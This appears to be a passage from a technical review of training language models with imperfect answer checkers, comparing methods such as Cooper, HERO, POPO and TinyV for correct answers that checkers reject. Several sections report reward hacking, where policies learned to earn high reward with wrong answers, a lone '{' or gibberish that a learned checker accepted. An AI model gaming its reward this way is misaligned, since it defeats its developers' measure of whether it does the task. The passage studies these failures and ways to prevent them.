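The gains are large, and ImplicitRM also beats the uncorrected method on Qwen3-4B. These results suggest that ImplicitRM produced a better ranking here, perhaps because its soft labels make it harder to memorize which responses got a copy. But the judge was told to count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%, and the paper does not report whether the policies stayed helpful. The feedback also came from the same kind of simulation, so the result does not show how ImplicitRM handles unequal propensities.

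A proper test would vary the propensities among good responses to the same prompt, because propensities can bias a GRPO update only when they differ within a group, as they do for 1/3 and 12/36. The contrast that motivates ImplicitRM, between factual questions and chat, is mostly between prompts. If users copy good factual answers 90% of the time and good chat replies 20% of the time, every score in a chat group shrinks by the same factor, and group normalization removes that factor.

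## Training on confirmed answers against constructed wrong ones

Propensities and class priors matter only because unconfirmed outputs enter the loss with uncertain labels. A developer who leaves those outputs out of the reward model's training doesn't need to estimate either. Confirmed outputs then supply the correct examples, but the wrong examples must come from elsewhere. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite confirmed solutions into wrong ones.

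They start by noting that Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, is more reliable in some cases than in others. They test on the 1,098 math outputs in a benchmark from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). At least two people labeled each output, and half are correct.

| | Math-Verify confirms | Math-Verify rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 534 |

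The rule has 96% precision and 63% recall. Qwen3-4B, a small language model acting as judge, accepted 543 of the correct outputs but also 58 of the wrong ones, a precision of about 90%. Hong and colleagues therefore use the rule to pick their correct examples.

The 96% precision depends on the benchmark's even split between correct and incorrect outputs. If Math-Verify's error rates stayed the same on questions where only 10% of outputs are correct, its precision would be 72%, and more than a quarter of the "trusted" positives would be wrong. Its accuracy also varies with answer type. On the whole benchmark, Yan and colleagues measured 85.6% on numerical answers and 51.6% on text answers. With balanced classes, these accuracies correspond to Youden's index values of 0.71 and 0.03.

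### How Cooper updates the reward model

Cooper trains the policy and the reward model together. For each question, one training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions.
2. The reward model, VerifyRM, reads the question, the reference answer and a solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. GRPO converts the 16 scores into advantages for the policy's update.
3. Math-Verify checks the same solutions, and Cooper picks one confirmed solution at random as the positive, o⁺.
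4. An assistant model rewrites o⁺ into a wrong solution, o⁻. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model's update lowers the pairwise loss −log σ(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)), where R is the raw score and σ is the logistic function.

The loss shrinks as the positive's score rises above the negative's. If a question yields no valid pair, for instance because Math-Verify confirms none of the 16 solutions, Cooper skips the reward model's update for that question.

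A hidden positive therefore never enters these updates, but it still affects the policy because VerifyRM scores all 16 solutions. If VerifyRM treats 12/36 as equal to 1/3, the policy is rewarded for that answer even though the rule rejects it.

Hong and colleagues justify step 4's check on the rewrite by the rule's high precision, but precision measures how often the rule is right when it accepts an answer, and this check relies on a rejection. In their own table, 204 of the 738 rejected outputs were correct. If an assistant rewrites 1/3 as 12/36, the solution is still correct, but the check would pass it as wrong. If 10% of rewrites still ended in a correct answer, about 4% of the negatives that pass the check would be correct. That share is small, but it would consist of correct answers in forms that the rule already misses.

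### Why rewriting removes some of the bias toward standard answers

In the running example, 87% of the confirmed outputs are in standard form. If the assistant changes the answer but keeps its form, both outputs in every pair have the same form. Any bonus for standard form then cancels out of R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), so learning one would not lower the loss.

The policy's own wrong outputs would not have this property, even with perfect labels. In the example, 60% of them are in standard form. When positives and negatives are drawn independently, the best score for a kind of output under the pairwise loss is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the positives to its frequency among the negatives. That ratio is 0.87/0.60 = 1.45 for standard answers and 0.13/0.40 = 0.32 for unusual ones. The reward model would therefore favor standard answers by a factor of 4.5, which is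 the ratio of the two propensities. A developer who replaced the rewritten answers with verified mistakes from the policy would bring the bias back.

It is less clear how well the assistant preserves form. The prompt specifies a similar length and wrong reasoning throughout, but not the format of the answer. If the assistant put half of the unusually formatted answers into standard form while making them wrong, unusual formats would be twice as common among the positives as among the negatives, and the reward model would learn to score them higher.

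Correct answers of a kind that the rule never confirms appear in no pair, so the updates don't directly raise or lower their scores. Those scores depend on what VerifyRM learned earlier and on how the updates generalize.

The rewriting may also add a bias, because the assistant writes every negative and none of the positives. A reward model can then lower its loss by recognizing the assistant's style. *RRM* (2024) tested a similar shortcut by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to just a tenth of the preferred responses in a training set. The resulting reward model favored responses with the prefix, even poor ones.

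Document retrieval is a closer parallel. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search models to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Models trained with irrelevant documents from a real collection scored between 56 and 77 on a 100-point ranking measure across four benchmarks. Models trained with irrelevant documents written by a language model scored almost zero on three benchmarks and 7 on the fourth, because they had learned to detect where a document came from instead of whether it was relevant. Mixing the two kinds of irrelevant documents gave lower scores than using the real ones alone on three of the four benchmarks.

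Cooper is probably less exposed to this. Its assistant is the model the policy started from, so their outputs are similar in style at first. But only the policy changes during training, and even the same model may write differently when asked to mislead. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) avoids asking for bad answers by having a model write a good response to a similar but different instruction and using it as the bad response to the original. For mathematics, this would produce well-written solutions to the wrong problem, which might be too easy to tell apart from real attempts.

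### The examples that VerifyRM never saw

Before Cooper's updates began, Hong and colleagues trained VerifyRM in the ordinary way on labeled outputs. They had 11 language models answer 5,917 math questions, which gave 65,087 outputs, and labeled each one using Math-Verify and the Qwen3-4B judge.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify confirms | 32,119 | 466 |
| Math-Verify rejects | 5,883 | 26,619 |

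The training set kept only the 58,738 outputs on which Math-Verify and the judge agreed, about 90% of the total. This filter makes the labels cleaner but removes most of the hidden positives. On the benchmark, the judge missed only 6 correct outputs, so it must have accepted at least 198 of the 204 that Math-Verify missed. The same counts imply that roughly four in five of the outputs that only the judge accepted were correct. If that share carries over to the training data, the filter discarded some 4,700 correct solutions that could have taught the reward model to recognize correct answers Math-Verify rejects.

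Discarding hidden positives is still better than labeling them wrong. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes. The training set then contains every wrong output but only a share e(x) of the correct ones, and the best score s(x) satisfies

s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = e(x) · p(x)/(1 − p(x)).

The learned odds that an answer is correct are the true odds multiplied by the propensity. In the running example, a reward model that scores answers by form alone gives standard answers 270/570 = 0.47 and unusual ones 40/240 = 0.17. Counting unconfirmed outputs as wrong gave 0.45 and 0.10, so most of the bias remains. The two methods differ much more when the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. An unusual answer that is 99% likely to be correct scores 0.95 here, compared with 0.20 when unconfirmed outputs count as wrong. The better the reward model is at recognizing correctness, the less the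 missing examples matter, except where the propensity is zero, because a form that appears in training only with wrong answers may look like a sign of error.

VerifyRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was 89.4% accurate on the benchmark's math outputs. Math-Verify scored 79.9%, and the best of four versions of xVerify, another trained verifier, scored 84.4%. The Qwen3-4B judge that helped label the data scored 94.2%, so VerifyRM is a smaller but somewhat less accurate substitute for it.

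An accuracy of 89.4% means VerifyRM made about 116 errors on 1,098 outputs. Even if all 116 were among the 204 correct outputs that Math-Verify missed, VerifyRM would still have accepted the other 88. It has therefore learned to recognize at least 43% of these hidden positives, although its training set contained very few. The overall accuracy doesn't show where the true figure lies between 43% and 100%. The reference answer presumably helps, since seeing that 12/36 equals 1/3 is easier than solving the problem.

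The same goes for accuracy during training, which Hong and colleagues report stays near 89.7% and varies by less than half a point. They take this as evidence that the updates do not destabilize the reward model, but a gain elsewhere could offset a loss among the 204. The benchmark's outputs also come from other models, so they may not resemble what the policy generates after many updates.

### The fixed reward model collapsed

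Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 math questions with three kinds of reward. The table gives accuracy on five tests, with the means calculated from the five scores.

| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.1% | 84.6% | 54.6% | 20.2% | 39.3% | 54.6% |
| Math-Verify's verdicts | 76.4% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 57.5% |
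| VerifyRM, fixed | 30.8% | 72.0% | 29.7% | 1.4% | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| VerifyRM, updated by Cooper | 77.0% | 87.7% | 58.1% | 23.2% | 44.2% | 58.0% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for the fixed reward model, but the five scores average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than the paper states. Around step 120, the fixed model's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell. The policy had found wrong outputs that VerifyRM scored highly. VerifyRM's weights were frozen, so its accuracy on the benchmark could not have changed during that run. A good benchmark score evidently does little to prevent a policy from learning to exploit a reward model's errors.

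With Cooper's updates, average rewards stayed around 0.5 and no collapse occurred. The advantage over plain Math-Verify verdicts is much smaller, at 0.5 points, and is the same for Llama-3.2-1B. Chance differences between training runs could explain a gap of that size. The experiments don't isolate any benefit to the policy from credit for hidden positives, because they don't measure how many rejected solutions VerifyRM accepted or whether those were correct.

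Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the reward model is an effective way to combat reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on the exploits discovered so far did not prevent hacking in clinical counseling and creative writing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with hacking that is harder to detect. Cooper has an advantage over such setups because each update includes a solution whose answer a rule has matched to a reference, a check that has no equivalent in creative writing.

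The choice of which verdicts to reuse for training also matters. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) also trains the policy and judge together, but it does so within a single model and uses all of the rule's verdicts, labeling every rejected output "incorrect". A correct output that the rule wrongly rejects therefore becomes a negative training example, and the model is even trained to correct it.

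*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tested a version of this design on programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. After five rounds, the model solved 77.1% of a held-out test on the first attempt, compared with 79.6% for GRPO alone, and its pass rate on the training problems kept rising in the sixth round. Batjargal and Tomuro ran each method only once and had switched off the training on correct-or-incorrect labels. The result is therefore evidence against sharing one set of weights between policy and judge, which Cooper doesn't do, and is little evidence about hidden positives.

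### HERO keeps the rule in charge

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, leave the reward model fixed and limit how much it can do. Their method, HERO, first splits the outputs for a question into those the rule confirms and those it rejects. Within each part it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With u as the rescaled score, the reward is

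−α + 2αu for a rejected output, and 1 − β + 2βu for a confirmed one.

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for questions whose answers are easy to check and to 0.1 otherwise. Rejected outputs then get a reward between −0.1 and 0.1, and confirmed outputs get at least 0.9. A rejected output therefore always gets a lower reward than a confirmed one, whatever the reward model's scores.

A hidden positive is therefore stuck in the lower band. In the earlier group of eight, with three confirmed answers of 1/3, one rejected 12/36 and four wrong answers, plain verdicts gave the 12/36 an advantage of −0.77. Suppose the reward model places it at the top of the lower band and the wrong answers at the bottom. If the confirmed scores are spread evenly, its advantage is −0.61 with α and β at 0.05, and −0.46 with both at 0.1. HERO reduces the penalty but still pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

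This reverses when the rule rejects the whole group. The rule's verdicts alone then give no gradient, but HERO still ranks the outputs by their reward model scores. Group normalization rescales the narrow band of rewards to full size, so the value of α no longer matters. If the group contains one hidden positive and the reward model scores it clearly above seven wrong answers at the bottom of the band, it gets an advantage of +2.65. But if all eight answers are wrong and the reward model scores one clearly above the rest, that one also gets +2.65.

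Relying on the reward model is risky. In Tao and colleagues' comparison on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the reward model at its loosest threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. When it supplied the only reward for training on hard-to-check questions, MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150, while the rewards kept rising.

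HERO did not collapse in this way. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 questions of either kind.

| Training questions | Test questions | Rule alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
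| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |

Hidden positives may explain some of these gains, but probably not all of them. In a separate comparison, spreading out the scores of rejected outputs alone raised accuracy on the hard-to-check tests from 62.2% to 68.4%. The largest gain over the rule, 9.4 points, came from training on hard-to-check questions. But training on questions whose answers the rule can check produced a gain of 9.2 points, and hidden positives should be few among those questions. The extra signal from groups with identical verdicts is a likelier cause of that gain. The hard-to-check training set doesn't isolate hidden positives either, because it consists of questions on which a sampled answer failed the check, and some of those answers were surely just wrong.

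Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a brittle rule can split the outputs in a biased way, and that a reward model trained mainly on checkable answers can be miscalibrated on other formats. These errors would compound if both occurred, because the rule would put an unusual correct answer in the lower band and the reward model would fail to move it to the top.

### POPO trains only on successes

A policy can also learn from confirmed outputs directly, without a reward model. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, propose a method they call POPO. Its main loss for a question is

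−Σ w(y) · log π(y), with w(y) = π(y) / Σ π(y′),

where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing output y, and both sums run over the confirmed outputs only. Further terms keep the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself and encourage variety.

Rejected outputs get no explicit penalty, but probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the confirmed outputs lowers that of the rest. Xu and Fang prove that, apart from the variety term, the loss pushes down the raw score of each rejected output in proportion to its probability, even if the output is correct.

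In the earlier example, the policy gives probability 0.5 to 1/3, 0.2 to 12/36 and 0.3 to the wrong answer 1/4. If the rule confirms 1/3, a small update that adds 0.019 to its probability takes about 0.006 from 12/36 and 0.013 from 1/4. The hidden positive, 12/36, becomes less likely, but the total probability of a correct answer rises. When GRPO penalizes 12/36 directly, that total can fall. The weights w(y) also add some bias, because they favor the confirmed outputs that the policy already writes most often.

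Xu and Fang argue that a few sampled failures give little information about the enormous number of ways to fail, which is a different motive from the concern here. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO solved an average of 63.1% of problems at least once in eight attempts across five math tests, and GRPO solved 61.2%. The headline result, 36.7% against 30.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, is a difference of two problems out of 30. With another 7-billion-parameter model, POPO and a GRPO variant tied at a five-test average of 66.2%.

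In one of their ablations, putting the rejected outputs back lowered the average on two tests from 37.3% to 30.7%. That version reinforces the rejected outputs along with the confirmed ones, so it doesn't test the effect of penalizing them. Zhu and colleagues did test penalties, and found that penalties alone worked about as well as full training. Dropping the rejected outputs avoids directly penalizing the hidden positives, but it also loses whatever the policy would have learned from its real mistakes.

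Whether to drop the passing or the failing outputs depends on which verdict is reliable. Some checks, such as a handful of public unit tests, can only expose errors. For these, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) do the reverse of POPO in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They penalize the outputs that fail and treat those that pass as unlabeled.

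## Re-checking some of the unconfirmed outputs

A developer who counts the unconfirmed outputs as wrong, reweights them or drops them still doesn't know how many are correct. The developer can either rely on an assumption such as SCAR or find out by having a second checker, usually a slower or more expensive one, look at some of the outputs that the first one rejected.

### What 69 extra checks reveal

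Suppose the developer in the running example re-checks a random tenth of the 690 unconfirmed outputs, and the second checker makes no mistakes. The sample should contain about 33 standard answers, 3 of them correct, and about 36 unusual ones, 16 of them correct. Scaling each form up separately gives

- for standard answers, 330 × 3/33 = 30 hidden positives, so e = 270/(270 + 30) = 0.90 and p = 300/600 = 0.50;
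- for unusual answers, 360 × 16/36 = 160 hidden positives, so e = 40/(40 + 160) = 0.20 and p = 200/400 = 0.50.

These are the true values, and calculating them required neither SCAR nor an anchor set. We can also use the sample to distinguish between the four explanations of the running example, which we couldn't do with the first checker's verdicts. The table gives the number of correct answers expected under each explanation.

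| Explanation | Correct among 33 standard | Correct among 36 unusual |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3 | 16 |
| Equal propensities (SCAR) | 17 | 2 |
| Checker misses no standard answer | 0 | 19 |
| Checker misses no unusual answer | 19 | 0 |

The third explanation is closest to the truth, but a single correct answer among the 33 standard ones refutes it. The chance of finding none is about 4%.

A sample this small leaves some error. The share of correct answers has a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/33), or about 0.05, among the re-checked standard answers and √(0.44 × 0.56/36), or about 0.08, among the unusual ones. Moving each share one standard error either way puts the propensity between roughly 0.85 and 0.95 for standard answers and between 0.17 and 0.24 for unusual ones. The estimates of p are off by about 0.03 for standard answers and 0.07 for unusual ones. For unusual answers, that is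 about as precise as propensity weighting would be with the exact propensities.

The estimate from re-checking may still not be precise enough for GRPO, which inflates small differences within a group. The two forms are equally likely to be correct, but the estimated gap between them could easily be 0.10 in either direction. Halving that error takes four times as many checks.

The developer can also train the reward model without estimating propensities. Each re-checked output had a one in ten chance of being selected, so it can enter the loss with its new label and a weight of 10. Confirmed outputs keep a weight of 1, and the 621 outputs that nobody re-checked are left out. The standard answers then have a total weight of 270 + 30 = 300 labeled correct and 300 labeled wrong. For the unusual answers, the totals are 40 + 160 = 200 correct and 200 wrong.

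The developer sets the chance that an unconfirmed output is re-checked, so unlike a propensity, this chance is known and never zero. The method therefore also works for unreduced fractions that the first checker always rejects.

The 69 outputs should come from different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight outputs for the same question, although they caution that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, re-checking all eight outputs gives about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent checks, and re-checking 69 outputs from nine questions gives about as much as 15.

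### Giving every rejected output a second look

If the second checker takes little enough compute, it can re-check every rejection during training and change the reward directly. *TinyV* does this with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers collected answers that the rule-based checker Prime Verifier had rejected, and had two larger language models label them. They added synthetic cases in which a model rewrote correct answers in other notations. They then drew 159,000 of the 638,000 labeled cases, half correct and half wrong, and used them to train the small model to read the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and to reply "True" or "False".

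The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, one with Prime Verifier's verdicts and the other with the small model re-examining each rejection. HardVerify-Math is their own set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
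| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule, then TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule, then TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, and training takes 6% longer. Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, and without it the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The other three tests may understate the benefit, though. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the other three and would have rejected some correct answers there too.

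Part of the gain probably comes from having fewer groups in which every output gets a 0, since the policy learns nothing from those groups. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct output for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the larger models that labeled the data.

The researchers chose training questions on which the rule was known to reject correct answers, so the experiment shows how much re-checking can help when hidden positives are common. Re-checking would recover fewer hidden positives on questions with plain numerical answers.

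Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried the same arrangement with an off-the-shelf model. Their rule-based checker had precision above 99%, so they kept its acceptances and passed only its rejections to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a large set of math problems, and measured accuracy on six tests. They also fine-tuned the second checker for its task and trained another policy with the fine-tuned version. The precision and recall in the table are averages over four problem sets and cover only outputs that the rule-based checker had rejected.

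| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Best average accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| Off the shelf | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

The off-the-shelf checker added 2.3 points, although it missed half of the hidden positives and about a third of the outputs it accepted were wrong. It increased training time by 25.7%, compared with 6% for TinyV. The difference is consistent with TinyV's design, which returns a one-word verdict. *TinyV* also describes a version that reasons first, which was set aside because it was too slow.

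On a set of general science questions, where the rule found only 47% of the correct answers, the advantage of re-checking grew to 3.6 points. We would expect this if the gain comes from hidden positives, though the two sets differ in other ways.

The fine-tuned checker was better on both measures but produced a worse policy. After about 450 training steps, the policy's rewards rose sharply while scores from GPT-4o, which graded the same outputs as a reference, kept falling. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The rule always rejects such answers, so they all reached the second checker.

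Huang and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of nonsense answer on a range of checkers. Some models accepted one kind more than half the time. The off-the-shelf checker accepted each of the six kinds they highlight between 5% and 26% of the time, so the policy trained with it may simply have been too weak to find answers that it would wrongly accept. xVerify-3B, which returns a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted each of those six at most 1.1% of the time. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

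### Correcting the rewards with an estimated miss rate

A cheaper design re-checks only a sample and uses the result to correct all the rewards. Suppose the rule accepted A outputs and rejected R, and a second checker finds k correct ones among n re-checked rejections. The estimated number of hidden positives is h = R · k/n, and the estimated false-rejection rate is

ρ⁻ = h/(A + h).

In the running example, h = 690 × 19/69 = 190 and ρ⁻ = 190/500 = 0.38. Cai and colleagues estimate ρ⁻ during training by having a small language model re-check about 10% of the rule's rejections, and they derive two ways to use the estimate.

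The *backward correction* looks for two replacement rewards, a for an accepted output and b for a rejected one, that are right on average. A correct output should average 1 and a wrong one 0:

(1 − ρ⁻)a + ρ⁻b = 1 and ρ⁺a + (1 − ρ⁺)b = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − ρ⁺)/J and b = −ρ⁺/J, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is again Youden's index. If the checker never accepts a wrong output, an accepted output gets a reward of 1/c and a rejected one gets 0. This applies Elkan and Noto's division by the recall to rewards. Dividing by J makes the corrected rewards noisy when the checker is poor. For example, at ρ⁺ = 0.4 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, they are 6 and −4.

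The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only ρ⁻. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted output's log-probability by ρ⁻ and that of a rejected output by −(1 − ρ⁻). A correct output then has an average weight of

(1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ − ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) = 0,

and a wrong one has an average weight of

ρ⁺ρ⁻ − (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻) = −J.

On average, the update doesn't directly change the probability of correct outputs, but it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Because probabilities add up to one, this points in the same direction as the update from a perfect checker.

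Gupta and Joshi report that when false rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain over the plain rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The larger gain is hard to explain from the algebra. The forward weight is the verdict minus the recall, r̃ − c, and in a plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. The backward reward is also a linear function of the verdict. When errors are random, uncorrected verdicts already give J times the right update on average, so both corrections can change only the size and noisiness of the steps. If one rate covers all formats, the preference for easily confirmed formats should also remain. In the running example, the forward weights average +0.28 for a correct standard answer, −0.42 for a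 correct unusual one and −0.62 for a wrong one.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that GRPO's group normalization would completely cancel the backward correction. To avoid this, they suggest either using Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, or dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

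They tested both on grade-school math problems, using reward models as checkers and converting their scores into yes-or-no verdicts. One checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which is close to the running example. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. However, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, here 1.70. Uncorrected rewards with a correspondingly weaker KL penalty should have the same effect, so they would have been a fairer baseline.

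Their experiments also happen to show how much accuracy can vary by chance. Standard GRPO with the backward correction alone is mathematically the same as standard GRPO without it, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The fall is probably variation between runs, although El Mansouri and colleagues read it as proof that the adjusted standard deviation is needed. At 3.7 points, it is larger than four of the six gains they report with real reward models on these problems.

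Wrong reference answers are a harder case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that when half of the references were model-generated wrong answers, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO and scored more than three points below training on clean data. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed even with the true error rates. A wrong reference affects every output for its question, and an error rate averaged over all questions doesn't identify which ones are affected.

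### Separate rates for separate kinds of answer

El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions and leave finer rates to future work. Removing the bias toward answers that are easy to confirm requires finer rates, and the choice of correction then matters. With ρ⁻ = 0.10 for standard answers and 0.80 for unusual ones, the backward correction is right for both, giving an accepted standard answer 1.11 and an accepted unusual one 5. The forward correction gives correct answers of both kinds an average weight of 0, but it gives wrong standard answers −0.90 and wrong unusual ones −0.20, so within a group it would favor the unusual mistakes.

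Estimating a separate rate for each kind of output requires re-checking enough outputs of that kind. If one kind makes up 1% of the 690 unconfirmed outputs, or about seven, a random sample of one-tenth has about an even chance of including none of them. The developer can instead group the unconfirmed outputs by answer type or format and sample the rare groups more heavily. This doesn't reintroduce selection bias as long as the developer records each output's probability of selection and weights the output by the inverse of that probability.

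Concentrating the checks can also help in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies that learn from their own majority votes. In that study, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

The rates also need re-estimating as the policy changes. If unusual answers grew from 40% to 80% of the running example's outputs, the checker's overall recall would fall from 0.62 to 0.34 even if the checker stayed the same. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training and publishing each with an interval.

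### When the second checker is wrong as well

All of these estimates assume that the second checker is right, but it may miss the same correct answers as the first. The off-the-shelf model in Huang and colleagues' experiments found 61% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected in one problem set and 33% in another. Suppose the second checker in the running example recognizes 90% of the hidden standard answers and 30% of the hidden unusual ones. The developer would then estimate that 50% of standard answers and 22% of unusual ones are correct. The ratio between the two scores falls from 4.5 to about 2.3, so the re-check removes only part of the bias, and the developer could mistake the rest for a real difference between the two kinds of answer.

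False acceptances distort the estimates in another way. Tao and colleagues observed that o3, a strong reasoning model, gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 test. A checker with those error rates would accept about 13 of the 33 re-checked standard answers, although only 3 are correct, and the estimated propensity of standard answers would be 0.68 instead of 0.90.

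If the developer knows the second checker's error rates, the backward correction repairs the estimate. The accepted share of the standard answers is 0.38, and (0.38 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.336 − 0.162) recovers the true 9%. The correction doubles the sampling error, because the denominator, J, is only about 0.50. Using the verdicts to estimate a rate also gives the policy less to exploit than the hybrid designs do, because an accepted "{" changes the rate but earns no reward itself.

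Estimating the second checker's error rates takes a smaller sample labeled by someone trustworthy. *Noisy Data is Destructive* gives an example from building a dataset of answers that were certainly wrong. The researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with that list by rule, and passed those that still looked wrong to a GPT-5 judge. They then checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the check on a fresh sample. The last sample contained no errors, so the judge's average error rate is at most 3% with 95% confidence. Its error rate on a particular kind of answer could be much higher. If only five of the 100 answers were of that kind and the judge was right about all five, the bound for that kind would be 45% at the same confidence level.

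Using several language models in place of a person helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

Formal proof is stricter but covers less. In a proof language such as Lean, a program checks every step. Gupta and Joshi report that, for three models, rewarding majority answers that passed a Lean proof worked about as well as training on true labels (in one comparison, averages of 35.40 and 35.56 over nine benchmarks). But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and the question and answer must first be translated into that statement. The pipeline behind this result had a precision of 84.5%. A failed proof attempt is also only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so formal checks alone produce another set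 of trusted positives and unlabeled outputs.

Some outputs, such as a long proof by a method that none of the reviewers know, will be too hard for any checker the developer can afford. The developer should then let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and report the estimate as a range. Suppose that of the 36 unusual answers in the sample, reviewers find 12 correct and 18 wrong and cannot decide on 6. There are then between 120 and 180 hidden positives among all unusual answers, and between 40% and 55% of unusual answers are correct, counting those already confirmed. These ranges do not allow for sampling error. Counting the 6 as wrong would give 40% and repeat the mistake that the re-check was meant to correct, which is treating unconfirmed answers as wrong.

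## Whether confirmable correct answers differ from the others

A checker's own verdicts can't show whether SCAR roughly holds for it. An audit can, if the auditors have another way to tell which answers are correct, such as human labels, agreement between language models, or rewrites that are correct by construction. Each of these methods can reveal only some kinds of hidden positives.

### How many correct answers rule-based checkers reject

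*TinyV* reports the largest audit of real outputs. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 math problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required format but failed the rule-based Prime Verifier, and had two larger language models compare each one with the reference answer. Both models judged 87,000 (38.5%) of these responses correct. The researchers then read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with one judgment. The true number may be higher, because the count leaves out responses that only one model accepted.

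The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so about 770,000 either passed or lacked a properly formatted answer. If nearly all of those passed, then with about 87,000 correct responses rejected, the checker's recall was about 770/(770 + 87), or 0.90. A checker can therefore accept nine in ten correct answers even though more than a third of the responses it rejects are correct, as long as the policy is usually right.

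The correct share of the rejections also varied by problem source, and was above 50% for CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems. This is limited evidence against SCAR, because a source with easy problems would have a higher share even if the checker were equally likely to confirm every correct answer. The share is π(1 − c)/(1 − πc), where π is the fraction of outputs that are correct and c is the checker's recall. At a constant recall of 0.90, it is 9% when half of the outputs are correct and 47% when nine tenths are.

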